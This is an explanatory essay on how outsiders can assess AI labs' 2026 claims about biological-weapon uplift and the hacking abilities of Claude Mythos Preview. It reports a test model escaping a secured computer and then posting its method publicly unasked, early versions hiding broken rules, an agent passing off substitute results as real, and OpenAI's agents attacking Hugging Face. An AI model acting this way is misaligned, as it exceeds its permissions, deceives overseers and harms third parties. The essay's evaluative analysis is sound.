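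General readers can easily get a simpler picture than the one Anthropic gives. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can't substitute for human expertise in developing these weapons. Anthropic expresses more concern than this suggests. It thinks the model can't replace *most* forms of world-class expertise but may now be able to in a few areas. It also thinks the model can probably make expert teams faster and more likely to succeed, which wouldn't require replacing their specialists.

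The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to hugobowne's notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, in *CB Threat Models*, the earlier test was whether the model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, get weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, the test was whether the model could stand in for scarce specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic described this as a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that Anthropic's own policy document calls the change a revision.

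He has a point, because Anthropic's June statement that Mythos 5 can "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups sounds much like the old definition. The model might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required damage on an enormous scale. But someone who read "CB-2 not crossed" in both April and June would have no reason to suspect that its meaning had changed.

A similar complaint arose in 2025, when Anthropic said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4, the next level of protection. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's policy didn't publicly define ASL-4, although in 2023 it had promised to do so before releasing a model at the level below. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. It may have been, but without a public definition of ASL-4, outsiders can't check whether a model falls below it.

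Anthropic still calls the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons low, though higher than for any previous Claude model. A low risk is compatible with its claim about uplift because few groups have both the resources and the desire to build such a weapon, and the safeguards should stop most of those who try to use Claude. However, the company thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted model, for example by stealing it.

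### Answering questions and writing plans

AI does very well on written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems from the research group SecureBio, Mythos 5 scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. xAI, which is not one of the two companies best known for their warnings, also claims biology abilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines" in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

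However, the result depends on the test. ChatGPT agent beat most experts on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, but it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. Neither test involved hands-on laboratory work.

Asking people to write a plan tests something closer to the real danger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), written for sceptics, describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference, which suggests that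 newer models are more helpful, although the two studies weren't identical.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version of ChatGPT agent. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience a great deal, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. It also got some details wrong in ways that could set a person with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars. When SecureBio gave the agent a task that required a specialist design program, the agent couldn't get the program to run, so it wrote a substitute and presented the results as if they had come from the original. A beginner probably wouldn't notice the substitution, though an expert might.

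Anthropic noticed a similar pattern with Mythos 5, which helped knowledgeable users most. If that is generally true, the familiar scenario of a chatbot turning an angry amateur into a virologist may not be the most worrying one.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people took part in the eight-week trial at a laboratory near Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

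Participants used a harmless virus, of a kind common in gene therapy, to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry as often as they liked.

The main measure, registered before the trial, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

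At one of the core tasks, growing human cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish the whole process.

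Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand.

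Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. The AI users were right that AI wasn't enough to get them through all the tasks, but they may have missed a modest benefit because they couldn't see how the other group was doing. The participants without AI probably expected too much of it. In this trial, at least, using AI helped correct exaggerated expectations but was a poor way to detect a small uplift.

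### Why the trial settles so little

These results count heavily against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn ordinary beginners into virus-makers. But the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit, because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true improvement to about 12% as statistically significant, and a 27% chance of missing an improvement to about 17%.

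The trial's result also can't be extended to later models or more skilled users. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, and all the other models were older. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photo for a model to examine, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. More training might have helped, although the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

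In other respects, a real attempt would be harder than the trial. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do the tasks separately. A beginner who finished the core tasks would still be far from completing a whole project alone.

Average results also may not show how much AI helps a dangerous person. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most concerned about resourceful, persistent novices, and a trial of 153 volunteers may include very few such people. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people whom AI helped more than others and found none, but they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people had succeeded at the other tasks.

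Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. It said the results would be important to its assessment of the risk. Those two organisations funded Hong and colleagues' trial, so this was almost certainly the study Anthropic meant. After the results came out, Anthropic continued to treat its new models as CB-1, which is defensible because the models had improved. But a careful trial takes months to run and months more to analyse, so a reassuring result will nearly always be about last year's models, and a company can keep saying, perhaps correctly each time, that its newest model may be different.

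### Small trials with experts

Anthropic's own trials in 2026 used newer models and more skilled people, but far fewer of them:

| Trial | People | Comparison | What they produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | Internet only | Basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planners with up to two days | Internet only | Written weapon plans | Much better plans with Claude |
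| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | 153 beginners | Internet only | Laboratory work with a harmless virus | No more people finished with AI |
| Anthropic, 2026, crop disease | 6 two-person teams | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | Written plans to protect a crop | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Anthropic, 2026, biological scenario | 5 three-person teams | No internet-only group reported | Written scenarios | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |

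Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were generalists. The two best plans came from generalist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

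Generalist teams took the top two places, but with only six teams, this could easily be luck. If all the teams were equally good, it would still happen one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result fits Anthropic's reading that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, but it would also happen fairly often if the specialists were slightly better. Because every team had Mythos 5, the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this.

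Anthropic says it can't validate the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced in its tests, so it doesn't know whether they would work. It also expects AI to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas and would continue with a plan even after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2 mainly because of these weaknesses.

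*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent critique of Anthropic's tests of the next version, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but argues that the conclusion rests on too few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three judging the help with chemical weapons, and much of the grading was subjective. The review also says that one automated test may have underestimated the model. Human participants had two or three hours to design genetic sequences, while the model could use about $50 worth of computing. The review estimates that this gave the humans 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

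The most important criticism is that no outside group seems to have checked the conclusion. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for some other dangers, but it disclosed no similar access for biology. Outsiders, including specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, did take part in its tests of Mythos 5. Their participation is useful, but an independent check would also require them to see all the results and judge whether the company interpreted them correctly.

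Even outside testers with direct access can have trouble measuring what a model can do. OpenAI let eight people from SecureBio try ChatGPT agent, but partway through, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after a few seconds instead of doing long research. It scored below an older model on two of the tests, so the results probably understate what the agent could do when it was working normally. A claim to have put strong security controls in place is even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's safety claims, notes that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

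### "It is all online anyway"

A common objection to these warnings is that the information is already on the internet, so a chatbot that repeats it changes nothing. *GPT Agent is standing by* records that Boaz Barak of OpenAI brought this up himself when the company released ChatGPT agent.

Anthropic intended its protections for Opus 4 to stop long, connected help that goes beyond what people can already do without a language model. It didn't intend them to stop people from finding single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic likewise described the danger as help that an attacker couldn't have got from other sources, such as the internet.

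Information can be public and still be hard to find or use. Someone whose washing machine has stopped can look up the manual and read 40 forum posts that contradict each other. A repairer who asks what noise the machine is making is much more useful, even if everything the repairer knows is in print. Anthropic argues that AI can help in the same way, by sorting good sources from bad ones and responding when something goes wrong. But a repairer who is sometimes confidently wrong can ruin the machine, and an AI that makes such mistakes can also set its user back.

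SecureBio came close to testing this directly by giving ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature. Some had an answer in only one publication. OpenAI's older o3 model got an average of 1.5 right, while the agent got 4. Finding the right papers was evidently the hard part, and better AI made it easier.

The trials with an internet-only group are the fairest test of the objection, because everyone in them can use the internet and only some also get AI. People with Claude did much better on written plans, so the objection is wrong there. For now, it still holds for beginners doing laboratory work, because AI didn't help more of them finish. That may be because the hardest parts needed steady hands, practice and time rather than information, or because the AI of 2025 gave poor information. In participants' chat logs, it often recommended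 the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

More than half of Hong and colleagues' internet-only group managed to grow human cells without a teacher, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. If beginners can get that far with the internet alone, the objection that AI adds less than the warnings imply is stronger, but it is also less comforting, because beginners faced fewer obstacles to begin with.

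The objection doesn't apply to new weapons, since nobody can look up a design that doesn't exist yet. A sceptic could argue instead that Mythos 5 is much better at combining published work than at inventing anything, but a later model might not have that weakness.

### What a lab could safely tell the public

Labs have to hold back some details, but most of what an ordinary reader needs to judge a claim isn't dangerous. Hong and colleagues published their success rates, the names of the AI models and the standard each task had to meet. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security first reviewed the risks and approved publication. Using a harmless virus made the study much easier to publish.

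A lab could explain what it compared the AI with. "Claude helped people write better plans" could mean better than the plans people wrote with no help, with a search engine or with last year's Claude. Only the comparison with a search engine shows what AI adds to the internet, and only the comparison with last year's Claude shows what the new model adds to the risk. A lab should also say who the people were and whether they answered questions, wrote a plan or did the laboratory work.

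A lab could describe the uncertainty in numbers that people can picture. Hong and colleagues' result might read: "Four of 77 beginners finished the main tasks with AI, and five of 76 finished without it. So few people finished that we would probably have missed it even if AI had doubled the success rate. The models were from mid-2025." This wording would not help anyone build a weapon, and it is harder to turn into a misleading headline than "High capability" or "cannot rule out". Anthropic also usefully disclosed in its 2025 post that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is.

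The public also needs to know who checked a lab's claims. In the autumn of 2026, the critique of the Mythos 5.1 tests cited a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports as an example to follow. Under this approach, an outside assessor would see the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion without the hazardous details. The lab could then name the assessor and say how much time the assessor had, what it wasn't allowed to see, who paid for the work and whether the lab could change the findings before publication.

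## Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 incidents and the charge of fear-based marketing

In April 2026, Anthropic asked the public to believe a claim about the hacking ability of a model that almost nobody could try, before most of the software flaws involved had fixes. Claims about hacking should be easier to check than claims about biological weapons, because a software flaw is safe to publish once people have fixed it.

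### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it didn't plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

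Anthropic withheld the model because the same skill helps attackers and defenders. If everyone got it at the same time, an attacker could use a flaw as soon as the model found it, while a defender would still have to write a fix and get people to install it. So Anthropic first gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

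More than a week later, 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic couldn't safely describe those in public, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash of its description, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover the description from the code or write a different text that gives the same code. When Anthropic later publishes a description, anyone can compute its code and compare it with the one from April. A match proves that Anthropic had the description in April, but not that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help.

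### Severe fallout and low catastrophic risk

Anthropic warned in the announcement that the fallout could be "severe" if such abilities spread. But in the 244-page system card, published the same day, it concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". Both can be true, because Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for extreme outcomes such as threats to human existence. A wave of attacks on banks and hospitals could be severe without being catastrophic in this sense. Still, someone who read only the announcement would get a very different impression from someone who read only the system card.

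Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, had not required it to withhold the model. The decision was voluntary, which made it more of a sacrifice than obeying a rule would have been, but the public can't count on those rules to lead to the same decision next time.

The card's most vivid story comes from a test of an early version of the model. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. The worrying part is that the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. But it had been told to escape and send the message, and retellings that leave this out make it sound as if the model rebelled.

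Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI told an alarming story about GPT-4 in the model's system card without mentioning the prompts and human help behind it. The article argues that system cards look like compulsory safety disclosures but are voluntary, and that frightening stories in them are excellent free advertising. Anthropic's card is less open to this criticism because it includes the instruction.

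Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The comparison makes sense, but journalists could write opposite headlines depending on which of the two claims they chose.

### How people reacted

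Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes him as writing that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had made the narrower claim that AI could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is only part of what is needed to shut down a power station.

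Scientific American reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and that the Bank of England had stepped up its testing of AI risks. Security experts disagreed about how much had changed. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology reported that many cybersecurity professors saw "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Mythos a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world.

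Swire and Martin also noted that security companies and heads of security at large firms have good reason to stress the worst case, since organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Banks' alarm is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Ignoring a real warning could cost a bank far more than preparing for an attack that never comes, so it makes sense for banks to act even if they think Anthropic is probably exaggerating.

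Others praised the decision. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it lucky that a public-spirited company had built such a model first. Two months later, however, Ball attacked Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

### "We will sell you a bomb shelter"

Sam Altman criticized the launch in a podcast interview, calling it "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them "a bomb shelter for $100 million".

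The joke is wrong about who was paying, at least at first, because Anthropic was giving away the $100 million as credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Altman also had a rival product to sell, and by September his own company was limiting access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. But he also made the more serious point that companies can use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group. Anthropic alone decided who would get the head start, and most of its named partners were very large companies.

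The related charge of regulatory capture is older. A company captures regulation when it gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay that compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

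404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes Amodei's reply. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, until it exempted all but the biggest labs. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but the law could still suit Anthropic better than its large competitors. 404 Media adds that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that warnings like Clark's are self-serving, because they make AI companies seem more powerful and valuable.

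The linguist Emily Bender, one of those critics, called such warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this distraction among ordinary readers, but their experiments didn't test what companies want people to look at, which is also part of Bender's charge.

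Fear also has drawbacks for a company. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in August, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem, but he denied that warnings from people like him are the main cause and blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments. Surveys do find widespread distrust, but they can't show that it is the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. If frightening people is Anthropic's marketing strategy, it probably works better on banks and software companies than on the public.

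### The technical case against the announcement

Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, made three objections. The AI critic argued that a test on the Firefox browser had switched off an important defence, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models. He felt that "we were played", though he accepted the demonstration as proof that better regulation and security were needed. He hadn't been able to use the model himself, as he acknowledged in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*

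He was right about Firefox. Browsers run code from websites inside a "sandbox", which is meant to limit the damage malicious code can do. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, so the model didn't have to escape it. Anthropic disclosed this in the card. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of another case, in which the model combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. If that account is accurate, the missing sandbox made one test easier but doesn't explain the model's ability.

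The objection about open-weight models is weaker. It relies on an experiment in which the security company AISLE tested eight existing models, and all of them spotted a flaw that Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had shown them the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, which made the flaw much easier to find. A commenter under Newport's article quotes AISLE's acknowledgement that a real search starts with the whole codebase and no hints. AISLE anticipated this criticism and argued that a well-designed system can narrow down the search in much the same way, but the commenter notes that AISLE didn't demonstrate this step.

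Newport argued that hardly anything about Mythos was new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, and Anthropic had already said that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown ones. On CyberGym, a test in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Newport called this "solid incremental progress" and recommended discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent can verify them.

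Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or given a rate of false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. A tool that reports 1,000 flaws is much less useful if 990 of them don't exist, because somebody has to check them all. Khlaaf also objected that withholding the model prevented experts from validating the claims. Another expert quoted there, Henry Ajder, thought the claims were substantial and not "security theatre".

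flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that the card's section on hacking doesn't count the unknown flaws or sort them by severity. The figure of "thousands" comes from the announcement and a separate blog post. Anthropic had a good reason not to describe flaws that nobody had fixed. But it could have published how many there were at each level of severity, and how many the software's own developers had confirmed, without helping an attacker.

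### What outside evidence found

Willison did one small check himself on the day of the announcement. He found an OpenBSD fix dated 25 March, in code that was indeed 27 years old, which confirmed that the flaw was real but not how it was found. He thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was probably justified. He thought so partly because maintainers of important software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, had recently seen AI-written security reports change from obvious rubbish to real findings.

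The UK AI Security Institute ran the best early test of what Mythos Preview could do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18.

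The simulation shows that the model can carry out a long chain of different tasks without a person correcting it. Users who see a chatbot lose track of a long conversation might not expect that. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If it is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

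Retrying may be much harder on a real network. The simulated network had no security staff and lacked common defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out. Martin compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

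The size of the improvement over Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the test:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | Little room left for improvement |
| Working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | No browser sandbox |
| Average progress in the simulated network attack | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps | No active defenders |
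| Complete simulated network attacks | None | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |

Newport saw steady progress in the first row, while Anthropic stressed the second. Neither is a fair summary. CyberGym can't show a large improvement by models that already score close to the maximum. Anthropic found that nearly every successful run of the Firefox test used the same two flaws, so the 181 attacks weren't 181 different discoveries. Mythos still did better than earlier models with those flaws removed.

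Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) settles much of the argument by distinguishing between finding a security flaw and exploiting it. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the results came from Anthropic and other labs, so the estimate isn't fully independent, but the institute's tests also showed a big jump.

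Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just given away a huge amount of free computing to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with as much computing. On curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. These results provide a small part of the information Khlaaf wanted.

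Newport was largely right that using AI to find software flaws wasn't new, and Anthropic was right that something important had changed. In May, Anthropic's researchers explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The April announcement had made that harder to see by giving so much attention to the thousands of flaws. In September, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, while still blocking riskier requests. This fits the view that finding flaws was less dangerous than turning them into attacks.

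Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger version with the same name. In its first evaluation, the institute reported that the model couldn't complete a second simulation focused on industrial equipment. According to Epoch, the institute later found that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

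### When agents attack without being asked

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did little damage, but it is important evidence because the agents broke into a working company's systems rather than a simulation. It weakens the argument that AI can break into systems only when researchers have removed the defences. But one attack can't show how often agents would succeed elsewhere, and getting into an AI company's systems doesn't mean they could get into a bank's.

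The attack also isn't direct evidence for Anthropic's April warning, which was mainly about people using AI to attack others, because here the agents did something their developer hadn't asked for. The Mythos card contains milder examples of this. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Even at that rate, a company whose staff and agents had a million interactions a week could see up to ten cases a week.

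Neither company waited very long to tell the public. Staff at Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, and the company described the model's misbehaviour six weeks later. News that OpenAI's agents were behind the July attack was public before September. But to judge whether a company was prompt, people need to know when it found out about an incident as well as when the incident happened. They also need to know what the agents had been told to do, so they can tell a deliberate test that went too far from an attack that nobody intended.

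OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret, because Hugging Face was free to talk about it. But nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the sandwich and the email if the company hadn't published the story. The public is therefore more likely to hear about incidents with an outside victim than about near misses inside a lab, so incidents can happen in a year when none make the news.

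An incident like this is also poor advertising. It might persuade investors that OpenAI's agents are powerful, but it would hardly appeal to a business deciding whether to give those agents access to its computers.

### An advertisement can be true

After a storm, a roofer knocks on the door and says some tiles have come loose. He wants to sell a repair, so he might say this even if the roof were fine. His motive is a good reason to check the roof before paying him, but it isn't evidence that the tiles are in place.

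The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Suppose someone thinks a new model is equally likely to be a dangerous advance or an ordinary improvement. They guess that the company would make a dramatic announcement 90% of the time for a dangerous advance and, because of the publicity, 60% of the time for an ordinary improvement. Hearing the announcement should raise their estimate that the model is a dangerous advance only from 50% to 60%. If a government tester next reports a result that is four times as likely with a dangerous advance as with an ordinary improvement, their estimate should rise to 86%. The company's motive makes its announcement less informative but has very little effect on the value of somebody else's test.

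Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reached a similar view in April. It judged that Anthropic's caution might be justified but the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt", and compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks the comparison misses an important difference. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model might do, while Anthropic made a specific claim about flaws in named software. Specific claims are easier to prove wrong, so a bluffing company takes a bigger risk by making them.

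### What a non-expert can check

Independent tests are the best check, and non-experts can use them without understanding the hacking. The most useful part of the institute's report is its plain list of the defences that the simulation left out. But outsiders usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, so the company can favour testers it expects to be friendly. Reports from partners are even weaker evidence. Mozilla, for example, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, but Anthropic had given Mozilla access, and some of the other partners sell security products.

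When Anthropic issued the warning, it gave up the chance to sell its best model to the public. The credits, worth $100 million at Anthropic's own prices, also used real computing power, though they probably cost the company less than that. But subscribers could buy Fable 5 about two months later, and DeepLearning.AI's article argues that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model was ahead of its competitors'. Customers who can't get a better model elsewhere will often wait. A sacrifice would be more convincing if the company made it while a rival was selling an equally good product, or if it brought no publicity.

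A company's past predictions are easy to look up but hard to score. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, which counts against OpenAI's warning in 2019. Sceptics also note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos on several hacking tests, without causing a disaster. However, Epoch found that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws, and the extra months of repairs may have prevented some attacks. If a warning leads people to fix the problem, it can look like a false alarm afterwards. Short-term promises, such as Anthropic's promise to report on Glasswing within 90 days, are easier to judge. Anthropic also acknowledges in its card that staff made several early claims that Mythos had independently produced a major research contribution. When it followed them up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different.

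An incident is hard to dismiss as hype when an independent victim can confirm it. But people hear only about the incidents that somebody notices and reports, and a dramatic story is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Agreement among rivals can be reassuring because competitors have reason to expose a false boast. Google joined Glasswing despite competing with Anthropic, but it also invests in the company. Altman mocked the Mythos warning in April, and by September OpenAI was giving similar reasons for restricting its own model. This shift is better evidence than agreement from the start would have been, although both companies benefit when people think AI is powerful. Rivals can also disagree for business reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July, Google and OpenAI signed a letter about open models that Anthropic refused to sign. Amodei denied ever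 wanting to ban open models and called the less capable ones "a public good", but he still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so such controls could protect its business, while its rivals could gain goodwill by signing the letter.

More people can now test the claims. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals. They can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked requests. This partly answers Khlaaf's complaint, because experts no longer have to work for one of the original partners to get access. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a member of the public who wants to know whether the danger is real has to find an expert who has access and is free to criticise the company.
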